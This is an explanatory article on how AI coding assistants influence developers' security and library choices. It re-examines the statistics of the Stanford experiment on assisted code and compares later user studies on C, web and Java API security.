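# How AI coding assistants affect developers' security and design choices

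## How does an AI coding assistant come to make a developer's choices?

An AI coding assistant uses a language model, a program that predicts text, to suggest or write code. GitHub Copilot, an early example, began in 2021 by suggesting the next few lines as programmers typed. Newer tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor can write, run and test a whole feature from a description.

Writing software involves many small decisions, such as which library handles encryption, how long a login lasts, or whether the program checks a file name before opening the file. Developers used to make these decisions themselves or copy them from colleagues, manuals and web forums, but assistants now make a good share of them. Some of these decisions affect security, because a wrong choice can leave a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make a program do things its owner did not intend to allow.

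Researchers who study such flaws rely on two reference lists. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is the standard catalogue of types of software flaw, each with its own number. The OWASP Top 10, from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a much shorter list of the most serious classes of web application flaw. To find flaws in large amounts of code, researchers often use static analysis, in which a program searches source code without running it.

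### From the surrounding code to a suggestion

A language model works on tokens, short chunks of text that may be a word or part of one. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The tool picks one, appends it and repeats the calculation. The probability of a whole suggestion of n tokens, given a context c, is therefore a product:

P(x₁, …, xₙ | c) = P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | c, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

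The context is the material the tool passes to the model, usually the developer's request, the code around the cursor and pieces of other files. For code completion, the editor assembles this material beforehand. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) explains that a coding agent can search the project and open files on its own.

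The probabilities come from training. A company runs the model over enormous amounts of text and public code and adjusts it to give a higher probability to the token that came next, so common code gets a high probability whether or not it is good. Suppose that seven in ten public programs continue from a certain point with function A and three in ten with function B. A well-fitted model will give A a probability of about 0.7. The way the tool picks tokens can then widen the gap. Many tools raise each probability to the power 1/T, where T is a setting called temperature, and rescale the results to add up to one. At T = 0.5, a split of 0.7 to 0.3 becomes 0.84 to 0.16, and as T approaches zero, the assistant comes to write function A every time, even though three in ten programs use B.

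Companies train their models further after this stage, for example by rewarding code that passes tests. This shifts the probabilities, but if a test checks only whether users can log in, secure and insecure login pages earn the same reward. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, traces the problem to the public repositories in the training data. Insecure patterns are common there, so a model's most likely output is code that works but is not secure.

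In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), OpenAI's researchers suggested that Codex, the model behind the first Copilot, could pick up "bad habits" from untrusted training data. When they asked for code that creates RSA keys or sets up AES encryption, both standard cryptographic methods, Codex models of several sizes frequently used clearly insecure settings.

*Eradicating the Unseen* (2025) examines a single flaw, path traversal (CWE-22), in more detail. A server with this flaw takes a file name from a visitor and opens the file without checking where it is. A visitor who puts "../" in front of the name can leave the public folder and read private files. After finding the vulnerable pattern many times in public code, the researchers asked several popular chatbots for code that does the same job. When the request did not mention security, 76 of 80 answers contained the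 flaw. When the request asked for secure code from the start, 56 of 80 did. When the researchers asked the chatbots to secure code they had already written, 42 of 80 answers were still vulnerable.

Memory allocation in C is a similar case. C programs often calculate how much memory to reserve by multiplying the number of items by the size of each. If the product is too large for the computer's number format, it overflows, wrapping round to a small value, and the program then writes past the end of the memory it reserved. According to *Broken by Default* (2026), public C code overwhelmingly lacks a check for this, and the models in the study consistently left it out too. Explicitly telling the models to guard against overflow had no measurable effect on these tasks.

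Newer models have since replaced the ones used in these tests. Most model makers also keep their training data private, so the claim that the flaws come from training is an inference from the match between public code and model output. The inference is plausible, and a different experiment gives it some support. If the flaws come from training, nearby bad code should matter less. *SoK* (2025) gave models either the flawed or the repaired version of 200 vulnerable functions covering 75 CWE types. Six models reproduced the vulnerability only slightly more often (1.0–5.5%) when given the flawed version, a difference that could be due to chance.

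The same mechanism can also favour security, since a model will repeat a safe pattern if that pattern is the common one. Veracode, which sells code-security tools, notes in its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) that models can learn some security problems as repeatable patterns more easily than others. In its tests, the code avoided the flaw being tested for in 56% of tasks on average.

### How much happens between two approvals

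AI coding assistants differ in how much they decide before the developer next has to approve their work. Code completion has the shortest interval, because the tool proposes only the rest of a line or a block before the developer accepts, edits or rejects it. In a chat, the developer describes a need and gets back a function or a whole file, which may contain a dozen decisions to review at once.

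A coding agent can go much further on one request. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, describe the loop on which agents run:

1. The agent's software sends the task description to the language model.
2. It checks the reply for tool calls, such as a request to edit a file or run a command, and for a signal that the task is complete.
3. If there are tool calls, it may ask the developer for permission before it runs the sensitive ones.
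4. It adds the reply and the results of the tools to the record, then sends the whole record back to the model.

The agent does not always need to ask permission in the third step. A developer can allow a tool always, case by case or never, or set the agent to accept every action. Even a developer who approves each step mostly approves actions rather than the choices behind them. For example, a request to run an install command shows the name of a package, but not which other packages could have done the job or whether the project needed one at all.

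With a highly autonomous agent, a developer may not look closely at the design until the pull request, the set of proposed changes that someone reviews before a project accepts it. About 87% of the pull requests that agents started on GitHub changed more than one file, compared with 79% of those with no detected agent, according to the company's annual figures, reported in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026).

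How much code AI writes depends on what one counts. The best survey figure for 2026 comes from *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), for which JetBrains, a programming-tools company, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July. On average, they reported that agents had written about 47% of their previous month's work code outright, and that they had written about 38% with some AI assistance and 27% by hand. (The shares add up to more than 100% because respondents chose ranges and JetBrains averaged the midpoints.) Developers vary widely. About 22% leave more than 80% of their code to agents, while C and C++ programmers still write 38% by hand on average.

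GitHub, the largest host of software projects, counts pull requests instead. According to Rojas, more than 40% of those opened in September 2026 began as an agent's draft, up from 17% in March. That figure is a minimum, because GitHub can count only the agents it can detect, and it does not measure the share of lines. Other estimates are lower. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026), a tracker of public projects, found signs of an agent in 32.5% of the pull requests it had sampled up to late September. DX (2026), which surveys developers at more than 500 organisations, put the figure at about 30% of merged code, but for the first quarter of the year, before most of the rise on GitHub.

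### Acceptance, omission and delegation

A choice can pass from developer to tool by three routes, and each leaves something different for the developer to notice.

One route is acceptance, in which the tool proposes a line and the developer takes it. The developer can see the suggestion and could reject it, but usually has no alternative on the screen to compare it with. How closely developers look varies with the work. Robbes and colleagues cite a study by Barke and colleagues that found two ways of using completion. Developers who know what they want prefer small suggestions that they can check quickly, while developers without a clear plan, for instance when using an unfamiliar library, prefer larger ones as a starting point. The second group hands over more decisions and probably knows less about how to judge them. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without the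 checking one would otherwise do, affects this route most.

Omission differs because nobody accepts or rejects anything. The developer does not ask for a protection, the common pattern does not include it, and the finished code lacks it. The path traversal and memory flaws above are both omissions. A reviewer sees only the code that is there, and has to know independently that a protection is missing.

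Agents in particular come to make a developer's choices through delegation. The developer asks for a result, and the agent picks a library or structure that the request left open. Robbes and colleagues give "implement feature X in module Y, using library Z" as an example of a detailed instruction. Without "using library Z", the agent has to find a library itself. If it installs one, the project gains a dependency, which is outside code that the project needs to run and whose flaws it inherits. The choice may also affect later work. Many projects keep guidance files, which are text files of conventions that the software feeds to the model at the start of later sessions. Agents sometimes write these files, so a library that an agent once picked on its own can become a standing rule of the project.

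### An example: "let users log in"

A developer who types only "let users log in" leaves at least four security decisions open. An assistant that returns a working login page has made all of them. Each of these decisions is a default, meaning what the assistant does when the request leaves a choice open.

| Choice left open | How the assistant may settle it | What the developer sees |
|---|---|---|
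| Password hashing method | Calls a common hashing function, perhaps with a cost setting | One line of code |
| Library | Imports a package; an agent also installs it | The import line and a new entry in the dependency list |
| Session design | Keeps the library's settings for how long a login lasts and how the browser stores it | Only the settings that the new code mentions |
| Limit on failed attempts | May add none | Nothing |

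Hashing turns a password into a scrambled value that nobody can directly reverse, so the site doesn't need to store the password itself. The choice of hashing function matters if a thief copies the database. An old, fast function such as MD5 lets the thief test billions of guesses a second, whereas bcrypt and Argon2 are slow by design. The developer can see the function's name, but will notice a problem only if they know the difference. Using bcrypt involves a second, smaller choice, the work factor. A work factor of 10 means 2¹⁰, or 1,024, rounds of work, and each increase of one doubles the work for both the site and the thief.

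The library is just as visible, though a developer could easily miss an extra line in a long list of dependencies. Session design is harder to inspect. If the new code does not set an expiry time, the library's default applies, and the developer would have to look it up in the documentation.

The limit on failed attempts is the clearest case of omission. Without one, an attacker can keep trying passwords on the login page indefinitely. This weakness is CWE-307 and falls under the OWASP Top 10's category for authentication failures. An ordinary test will still pass because the page works for honest users. Static analysis may not help much either. A scanner can find a call to MD5 by searching for its name, but it can't find a missing limit that way, and the limit might properly be in another file or on a separate server in front of the application.

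The type of assistant affects how the developer encounters these four choices. With code completion, the developer sees the hashing line on its own and accepts or rejects it. An agent may include the same line in a change to eight files and present it after the tests have passed.

### What "drift" could mean

One login page matters little outside its own project. The larger concern is drift, a systematic shift in many developers' choices towards what their assistants propose. (The trade press also uses the word for a narrower problem. Constantin (2026), in *‘Serious questions’ on AI coding drift as agents miss firms’ own code*, reports a finding by the company DesignVerse that unmanaged agents used firms' own existing code less than 60% of the time on older systems.)

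Claims about drift often fail to distinguish between what models propose, what developers accept and what changes across many projects. Anyone can measure proposals by sending a model the same open request a hundred times and counting the libraries it suggests. Measuring acceptance requires watching developers and comparing them with similar developers who work without the tool, since someone who accepts a popular library might have chosen it anyway. Measuring change across projects requires records from thousands of them over time, and some way to separate the assistants' influence from the effect of a library getting better or more fashionable.

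An example with invented numbers shows how much the three can differ. Suppose that half of all projects would use library A without an assistant, and that the assistant proposes A in 90% of requests that leave the choice open. Half of developers leave it open. Of these, four in five keep whatever the assistant proposes, and the rest go back to their own preference. Library A's share among developers who left the choice open is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82%. Across all developers it is 0.5 × 82% + 0.5 × 50% = 66%. The assistant has raised A's share by 16 percentage points, a large effect but much smaller than a test of the model alone would suggest.

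The change across projects is also the hardest of the three to trace to assistants. Code completion leaves no mark in a project's files, so nobody can later tell which lines a developer accepted. Agents leave marks such as guidance files and co-author notes, though developers can switch the notes off. Robbes and colleagues used such marks to estimate that between 22% and 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects had adopted coding agents by February 2026. Researchers can therefore compare projects before and after they adopted agents, but they have much less evidence for the earlier years, when completion was the main form of assistance.

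## What did the Stanford experiment on AI assistants and insecure code find?

The belief that AI coding assistants make code less secure comes in large part from a Stanford University experiment. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave programmers a set of small tasks and let some of them use an assistant. They concluded that people with the assistant wrote significantly less secure code and were more likely to believe their code was secure.

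The claim spread well beyond the researchers' own field. The security writer Bruce Schneier repeated it in *Code Written with AI Assistants Is Less Secure* (2024), but cautioned that it applied to "today's programmers using today's AI assistants". *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of 15 professional engineers, still cites the experiment for both parts of the claim. The numbers behind the claim are smaller and less certain than these citations suggest.

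### Who took part, and how

The researchers recruited 54 people, mostly students at two large US universities, plus a few professionals from four companies. Volunteers first had to work out what a short loop would print. After excluding those who failed or quit, the researchers analysed results from 47 people, 33 with an assistant and 14 in a control group without one. They assigned people at random, aiming for two assisted participants to every control because they wanted more data on how people use an assistant. Two-thirds of the 47 were undergraduates, and 62% had programmed for five years or less.

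All participants had up to two hours and a web browser, and could install any library. The assisted participants also had a panel connected to codex-davinci-002, a 2022 OpenAI model. They typed prompts into it and could change the temperature and response length. They copied whatever they wanted from the responses into their own code, so they saw every line before using it.

The study had six tasks, but the researchers dropped one because many participants misread it. Two researchers graded the answers by hand and watched the screen recordings to find the source of each mistake. Perry and colleagues first posted the paper in November 2022 and published it at a security conference a year later. Some of the grades changed between the two versions, which matters for the database task.

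The final grades, converted from percentages back into numbers of people, were as follows. The remaining answers were partly secure or impossible to classify.

| Task | Secure, 33 assisted | Secure, 14 controls | Insecure, 33 assisted | Insecure, 14 controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text (Python) | 7 (21%) | 6 (43%) | 17 (52%) | 2 (14%) |
| Sign a message (Python) | 1 (3%) | 3 (21%) | 0 | 0 |
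| Open files from one directory only (Python) | 4 (12%) | 4 (29%) | 24 (73%) | 7 (50%) |
| Add a row to a database (JavaScript) | 12 (36%) | 7 (50%) | 12 (36%) | 3 (21%) |
| Turn a number into text (C) | 7 (21%) | 2 (14%) | 11 (33%) | 6 (43%) |

### Encryption

The largest gap between the groups was in the encryption task, which required participants to encrypt and decrypt a text with the same secret key. More than half of the assisted participants gave an insecure answer, compared with two of the 14 in the control group. If the assistant made no difference, the probability of a gap at least this large would be 1.7% (p = 0.017). Many of the assisted participants used trivial ciphers that an attacker can easily break, such as one that replaces each letter with another.

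Other mistakes were harder to see. Participant 1010 had a doctorate and 48 years of programming experience, and had taken a security class. The assistant gave this participant code that used AES, a standard cipher, in a mode called EAX, which produces the encrypted text and a tag, a short value that lets the receiver detect tampering. The assistant's code did not return the tag, so the participant assumed it was unnecessary and left it out.

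### The restricted directory

The directory task was the only one that explicitly required a protection. Participants had to write a function that opens a file at a given path but refuses any file outside a directory called "/safedir". This restriction is meant to prevent path traversal, the flaw that *Eradicating the Unseen* later found in most chatbot answers.

Participant 1004 first asked the assistant for a function that opens a file, then added that the function should not open files outside "/safedir". The assistant returned a function that checks whether the path starts with "/safedir", and the participant accepted it. The check looks reasonable and rejects paths that are obviously outside the directory, such as "/etc/passwd".

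A request for "/safedir/../etc/passwd" would pass the check because the path starts with "/safedir", but the ".." leads back out of the safe directory to "/etc/passwd", a system file.

Even if a program bans "..", a path can still leave "/safedir" through a symbolic link, which is a directory entry that points to somewhere else on the computer. The researchers tested each answer with the path "/safedir/b/a.txt", where b was a link to a directory outside "/safedir". This path starts with "/safedir" and contains no "..", but the file is outside that directory.

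A secure function has to do things in a different order:

1. It resolves the path, following every ".." and every link until it has the real location of the file.
2. It checks whether the real location is inside "/safedir".
3. It opens the file only if the answer is yes.

If the code resolves the path before checking it, "/safedir/../etc/passwd" becomes "/etc/passwd" and fails the check. Perry and colleagues report that the assistant's code often checked the start of the path but typically didn't resolve the path first. Participants who gave secure answers tended to know about this step already or to find it by searching the web. Assisted participants were more likely to mishandle links (p = 0.019). They also gave fully secure answers less often, 12% against 29%, but this is weaker evidence. The researchers do not report a test of that difference, and a chi-squared test, which they used elsewhere,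 gives p = 0.17.

### How a library weakened the signatures

Only one assisted participant signed a message securely, and the usual mistake came with the library. A digital signature lets anyone check that a message came from the holder of a secret key. The task asked for ECDSA, a common signature method, which needs a fresh random number k every time it signs. Pornin (2013), in *Deterministic Usage of the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA)*, gives the central step, in which all the arithmetic is modulo a large prime number:

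s = (h + x × r) / k

Here x is the secret key, h is a number computed from the message, and r is a number computed from k. The signature consists of r and s, so an attacker who sees a signed message knows everything in the equation except x and k.

If a program uses the same k for two messages, r is also the same for both. Subtracting one equation from the other removes x and gives k = (h₁ − h₂) / (s₁ − s₂). The attacker can then calculate the secret key, x = (s₁ × k − h₁) / r, and sign anything in the victim's name. Pornin warns that attackers may be able to exploit even a slight bias in k, and that automatic tests cannot reliably show whether the source of randomness is good enough.

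One library the assistant proposed was ecdsa. Its maintainers state on its PyPI page, *Pure-Python ECDSA and ECDH*, that it "was not designed with security in mind" and that nobody should use it in production. Its ordinary function takes k from the operating system's random number generator, which is a weakness only if the generator fails. A safer function uses Pornin's method to derive k from the key and the message, but developers have to call it explicitly.

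The assistant gave Participant 1008, who had programmed for 44 years, signing code that was missing an import line. The error message pointed to the ecdsa library, so the participant imported it, wrote some tests and submitted the code when they passed. None of these steps would have shown the participant the warning on the library's page. In lecture slides on the experiment, Perry and colleagues suggest that the control group did better because they visited the documentation, while the assisted participants relied on the assistant.

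That explanation can account for only part of the result, because most of the unassisted participants made the same mistake. Unsafe randomness was the only flaw in 20 of the 33 assisted answers and in 9 of the 14 unassisted ones. The researchers could not classify another 12 assisted answers and two unassisted ones, often because the code did not run or used an unknown library. Only one assisted answer and three unassisted ones were secure, so the difference in secure answers (p = 0.039) depends on very few people. If one of the three unassisted participants had given an insecure answer, the same test would give p = 0.15. Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to such small counts, gives p = 0.07 for the actual results.

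### The database and C tasks

The database task asked for a function that adds a student's name and age to a table. An insecure answer pastes the name into the database command, so an attacker can enter a "name" that ends with extra commands, which the database will carry out. This attack is called SQL injection, and the standard defence is a prepared statement, which sends the command and the values separately. The assistant sometimes used prepared statements but more often pasted the values into the command.

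The published figures for this task conflict. According to the text of the final version, 36% of assisted participants and 7% of controls wrote vulnerable code (p = 0.041). Its results table gives 21% for the controls, which is three people instead of one. The table is probably right, because its rows add up to 14 controls and match the text's figure of 64% for controls who gave a correct solution.

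The 7% appears to be left over from the paper's first version, where Perry and colleagues gave it in both the text and the table, with the same p-value. Recalculating with three control participants whose code was vulnerable raises p from 0.041 to about 0.32. The database task then offers little evidence of harm, although its result is one of the two the researchers single out in their introduction.

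In the C task, participants had to turn a number such as 7000000 into the text "7,000,000". The assistant had trouble producing C and often returned JavaScript or Go instead. Assisted answers were secure more often than unassisted ones (21% compared with 14%), but some participants had solved an easier version of the problem, which left less room for mistakes.

Assisted participants introduced more integer overflows. In an example from the slides, the code multiplies a negative number by −1 to make it positive. This fails for the lowest possible integer, which on most computers is −2,147,483,648. The highest is 2,147,483,647, so the lowest has no positive counterpart, and multiplying it by −1 gives the same negative number back.

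### How strong is the evidence of harm?

Researchers usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05. Several of the simple comparisons meet this threshold, but they don't account for differences between participants, such as whether someone had taken a security class. With many comparisons, a few are also likely to fall below 0.05 by chance.

Perry and colleagues addressed both problems with logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor changes the odds of a secure answer while holding the others constant. The factors were use of the assistant, having taken a security class, student status and years of programming. Because they ran five regressions, one for each task, they applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which ranks the five p-values and compares the smallest with 0.01, the next with 0.02 and so on up to 0.05. The smallest p-value for the assistant was 0.018,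 on the encryption task, which missed the 0.01 threshold. The next smallest was 0.166.

Pooling the tasks gives a better overall estimate. The coefficient for having the assistant is −0.63, with a standard error of 0.33 and p = 0.056. Raising e to the power of the coefficient turns it into an odds ratio:

Odds ratio = e^(−0.63) ≈ 0.53

95% interval = e^(−0.63 ± 1.96 × 0.33) ≈ 0.28 to 1.02

The best estimate is that the assistant roughly halved the odds of a secure answer. If half of all unassisted answers were secure, about 35% of assisted ones would be, with an interval from 22% to just over 50%. The interval for the odds ratio just includes 1, which would mean no effect. Not having taken a security class had almost the same estimated effect (−0.65, p = 0.049).

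The true uncertainty may be larger because each person answered up to five questions, and someone who is careful with one is likely to be careful with the others. A regression that treats each person's answers as unrelated will produce too narrow an interval. The result also depends on what counts as secure. For the regression, the researchers counted partly secure answers as secure in the encryption and directory tasks but as insecure in the signing task, because the flaws differed in severity.

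The assistant may still have done harm. An experiment with only 14 controls can easily miss a real effect, and the estimates for four of the five tasks point towards harm. But the pooled result doesn't support the phrase "significantly less secure" in the paper's abstract. In a 2023 workshop abstract for *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, the researchers wrote only "less secure".

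### Were people with the assistant more confident?

After each task, participants rated how far they agreed that they had solved it securely, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). On every task, the assisted group's average was higher. Perry and colleagues printed the averages in the 2022 version, before the grades changed:

| Task | Insecure answers, assisted | Insecure answers, controls | Secure answers, assisted | Secure answers, controls |
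|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | 3.5 | 2.0 | 3.11 | 3.43 |
| Signing | 3.43 | 3.11 | 5.0 | 3.33 |
| Directory | 3.94 | 3.33 | 3.25 | 3.4 |
| Database | 2.71 | 2.0 | 3.42 | 2.88 |
| C function | 3.75 | 2.8 | 3.38 | 3.0 |

The gap in confidence is most consistent among people whose answers were insecure. In the encryption task, participants without the assistant who gave insecure answers tended to doubt them, while those with the assistant leaned towards thinking theirs were secure. On three of the five tasks, assisted participants with insecure answers were also more confident than assisted participants with secure answers.

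On every task, assisted participants who gave insecure answers also reported more trust in the assistant to produce secure code than those who gave secure answers. On the directory task, their average ratings were 4.0 and 1.5, respectively.

These averages come from very few people. Only four assisted participants gave a secure answer on the directory task, and only one did on the signing task. The researchers do not report a significance test for the confidence gap, so this half of the famous claim has less statistical support than the other. It is unclear whether trust led to insecure code. Participants gave their ratings afterwards, and someone who already knew about symbolic links could have spotted the assistant's mistake and so trusted it less. Later research on why developers accept insecure suggestions addresses this question more directly.

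### Copying, editing and prompting

The recordings also show that on the encryption task, participants without security experience copied 22% of the assistant's outputs into their own code, while those with experience copied 9%. On the database task, the figures were 25% and 7%. The two groups differed little on the other tasks, and nobody copied any of the assistant's output on the C task.

Perry and colleagues also measured how much each final answer differed from the closest output the assistant had produced. The difference was large in 87% of secure answers. They suggest that getting to a secure answer may take informed editing. But code that a participant wrote from scratch would also differ greatly from the assistant's output, so this measure can't be used to tell whether participants edited that output or ignored it.

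Participants with the assistant sent an average of 4.6 prompts per task, and only 1% of all prompts mentioned security. About a third of the prompts closely resembled the assistant's previous output, because people fed its code back in and asked it to continue. One participant accepted the ecdsa library this way and kept building on it. Prompts that closely resembled earlier output were much less common among the prompts that led to secure answers.

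Participants who changed the temperature setting also did better. On the encryption task, 20% of them gave an insecure answer, compared with 70% of those who left it at the default of zero. A higher setting may have produced less common and safer code. But participants chose whether to change it, so those who did may have been more skilled or more persistent.

### What a student sample and a 2022 model allow one to conclude

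Forty of the 47 participants were students, and only one of the other seven was in the control group, so the experiment can't estimate how an assistant affects working developers. Perry and colleagues acknowledge that professionals may know more about security and have more reason to test their code, and that no participant's job depended on the results. Companies also normally review code changes before using them, which might catch a trivial cipher, though perhaps not a missing authentication tag.

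The choice of model also limits the conclusions. Codex-davinci-002 came out before ChatGPT and sometimes failed to stick to the programming language a participant wanted. Its error rates are weak evidence about current models, which researchers can test directly for security. How people respond to a plausible but flawed answer depends less on the model, but later experiments have to show whether other developers respond the same way.

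The assistant probably made encryption code less secure for inexperienced programmers using that model. The signing and directory results suggest the same effect with less certainty, and the database and C results add little evidence. The experiment gives good reason to suspect a wider effect, but it was too small to estimate how large that effect is.

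## Have later experiments with developers found the same?

Other experiments have mostly not found the same. Four of them, one from about the same time and three later, compared developers working with and without an ordinary assistant, and none found a statistically significant overall loss of security. But in all four, people in both groups left flaws in their programs, and in the most recent one nobody wrote a fully secure solution.

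### Students writing C

At about the same time as the Stanford study, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues gave computer science students two weeks to complete 11 functions of a shopping-list program in C (*Lost at C*, 2022). The program keeps its items in a linked list, in which each item stores the memory address of the next, so programmers have many chances to read or write the wrong part of memory. Half the students had a code completion tool modelled on Copilot, and everyone could use the internet.

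Three of the researchers then read the submissions together, without knowing who had used the assistant. They counted flaws per line of code and treated a flaw as severe if its type was on a list of the 25 most dangerous CWE types. On average, the assisted students' code had up to 22% fewer severe flaws per line.

With only 58 students, that difference could be due to chance. A small experiment that finds no harm also proves little, because it may simply have missed it. Sandoval and colleagues therefore used a non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to check that a treatment's side effects stay within a tolerable limit. An ordinary test assumes that there is no difference and asks whether the data contradict this. A non-inferiority test assumes that there is harm beyond the limit, and asks whether the data contradict that. With a limit of 10%, the assumption to disprove was:

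severe flaws per line with the assistant > 1.10 × severe flaws per line without it

For functions that compiled, meaning that the computer could turn them into a runnable program, p was 0.04. So the researchers could conclude that the assistant raised the rate of severe flaws by no more than 10%, if at all. For functions that also passed the basic tests, p was 0.06, so the conclusion doesn't quite hold for the code people are most likely to use. The 10% limit is also a judgement, which the researchers took from medical studies because software security has no agreed figure.

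The result also depends on counting flaws per line. Assisted students wrote more code, averaging about 281 lines compared with the control group's 248. They averaged 2.21 severe flaws per compiling function, slightly more than the control group's 2.09. More of their functions compiled, so those functions contained 451 severe flaws in total, compared with 290 for the control group.

Sandoval and colleagues traced the sources of the 564 flaws of all kinds in the assisted students' code. The students had introduced 63% of the flaws by hand, and 36% came from suggestions they had accepted, with or without changes. Because the students had written 60% of the code by hand, flaws were about as common in their own lines as in the assistant's.

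The researchers also used the recordings to trace one mistake, which was storing the address of an item's name instead of copying the name. If another part of the program later released that memory, the list would point to something that was no longer there. Among the 24 assisted students who made this mistake, it first appeared in a suggestion for 17. For the other seven, it appeared first in their own file, and the assistant also suggested it to five of them.

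The experiment's main weakness is that only 58 of the 105 students who signed up finished. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, but the dropouts may have made the groups less comparable. If the assistant helped weaker programmers finish when they would otherwise have given up, the assisted group would contain more of them, and the assistant would look worse than it was. If it instead frustrated weaker programmers into quitting, it would look better than it was. Each group ended up with 29 people who reported similar experience, which is reassuring, but the groups may still have differed in how careful their members were.

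### An easier and a harder problem

In *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot*, Asare, Asokan and Nagappan (2023) had each participant solve one problem with Copilot and another without it, which takes fewer people than using a separate group for each condition. The 25 participants, 19 of them graduate students, had an hour for each problem and knew that they should write secure code. Both problems were in C. One was a sign-in function, and the other, which proved harder, processed a file of transactions.

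Two people checked each working solution for 11 or 12 possible flaws and scored it from 0 (every flaw present) to 100 (none). On the sign-in problem, the median score was 82 with or without Copilot. On the transaction problem, the median was 54 with Copilot and 42 without.

Asare and colleagues report in their abstract that access to Copilot "accompanies a more secure solution when tackling harder problems", and later papers have repeated this as a finding. The evidence is very thin. Only 18 people solved the transaction problem. The ten with Copilot averaged 5.2 flaws each, compared with 6.0 for the eight without it. A difference at least this large would often arise by chance (p = 0.36). Across both problems, the average score was slightly lower with Copilot, at 65 compared with 66.

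On the harder problem, people without Copilot were generally less confident that their solutions were secure. They also scored somewhat lower, so the difference in confidence is not clear evidence that Copilot made anyone overconfident.

### A web application

Sandoval (2026), in *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?*, looks back on the shopping-list experiment and warns against taking "no worse than control" to mean "safe". Anyone writing C introduces so many flaws that they can hide a difference between groups. On a web application, where login and injection flaws are more common, the result might even reverse.

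*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these experiments. The researchers recruited 159 developers through the freelance platform Upwork to write part of a website in Python, where users could register, log in, and add and delete links. One group used no AI, one used the free version of Google's Gemini, and one used the paid version. The researchers asked everyone to pay attention to security.

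They checked the 138 working solutions for five flaws. Besides SQL injection and insecure password storage, these included cross-site scripting, where text that one visitor enters runs as code in another visitor's browser. In cross-site request forgery, a different website makes a logged-in visitor's browser send a request the visitor never intended. The share of solutions with each flaw was:

| Flaw | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
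|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Cross-site request forgery | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Improper input validation | 83% | 90% | 78% |

On average, developers without AI avoided 1.81 of the five flaws, those with free Gemini avoided 2.07 and those with paid Gemini avoided 2.26. The differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.077), but they suggest a small benefit from AI, mostly in storing passwords safely and preventing SQL injection. Almost nobody in any group protected the site against request forgery.

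General programming experience did have a significant effect. An increase of one standard deviation, or about five years, raised the odds of avoiding a flaw by 23%.

Participants worked on their own computers, so the researchers had to trust them about which tools they used. The researchers excluded 30 of the 189 participants for not following instructions, including seven in the control group who said they had used AI. If others in the control group used AI without saying so, the experiment would understate any benefit or harm from it.

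Developers also rated the security of their own solutions. On a seven-point scale, the averages were 5.23 without AI, 5.41 with free Gemini and 5.48 with paid Gemini. The researchers do not report a statistical test of these small differences. The developers without AI thought well of their security although they had avoided fewer than two of the five flaws on average, so developers can evidently be overconfident without an assistant.

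### Professionals using security libraries

*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) observed developers more closely than the other experiments did. The researchers chose two Java APIs that developers often misuse. An API is the set of functions through which a program uses a library or an online service. They recruited 44 professional developers through the platform Freelancer, and each did one task with GitHub Copilot, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the other without any AI. The researchers varied the order of the tasks and which one each developer did with Copilot, so that 22 people did each task with it and 22 without.

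Participants worked on remote computers that recorded their screens. The recordings let the researchers exclude five people for breaking the rules, for example by apparently using AI when it wasn't allowed. All participants knew the researchers would judge their work on both function and security.

In the simpler task, participants wrote a function that connects to a server using TLS, the encryption behind secure web addresses. The server presents a certificate, and the program should check that a trusted authority issued it and that it names the intended server. All 44 participants produced working code, taking an average of 14 minutes with Copilot and 26 without.

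In the other task, participants had to write a program that counted the unread messages in a user's Gmail inbox. The user gave permission through OAuth, which lets a program access someone's account without learning the password. Without Copilot, 10 of 22 participants (45%) produced working code, in an average of 62 minutes. With Copilot, 20 of 22 (91%) did, in an average of 23 minutes. The effect on working code remained significant after the researchers accounted for participants' experience (p = 0.007).

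No solution to either task was fully secure. The researchers looked for nine types of misuse, excluding OAuth programs that were far from working:

| Task | Misuse | What can go wrong | Without Copilot | With Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connection | Outdated or unspecified TLS version | An attacker exploits known weaknesses in old versions | 19 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Connection | Accepting every certificate | An attacker poses as the server | 2 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
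| Connection | Not checking the server's name | A certificate for another site is enough to pose as the server | All | All |
| OAuth | Keeping the program's own secret in the code or an unencrypted file | An attacker impersonates the program | Present | Present |
| OAuth | Saving access tokens unencrypted | An attacker who copies a token can reach the user's data | All who saved tokens | All who saved tokens |
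| OAuth | No "state" value linking the reply to the user's session | An attacker slips a forged reply into the session | All | All |
| OAuth | Not authenticating the service provider | The program may deal with an impostor | All | All |
| OAuth | No PKCE, a check that the program collecting the access is the one that requested it | An attacker uses an intercepted code | All | All |
| OAuth | Unencrypted transmission | An attacker reads the traffic | 2 people | Nobody |

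Copilot had no significant effect on these misuses. For the missing name check and three of the OAuth misuses, everyone in the control group made the mistake, so the experiment could not have shown Copilot making the result worse, and it showed no improvement.

For the two certificate checks, the design of the library seems to have mattered more than the assistant. Java checks who issued a certificate by default, and only three of the 44 participants turned this check off. Developers have to add the name check themselves, and none of the participants did.

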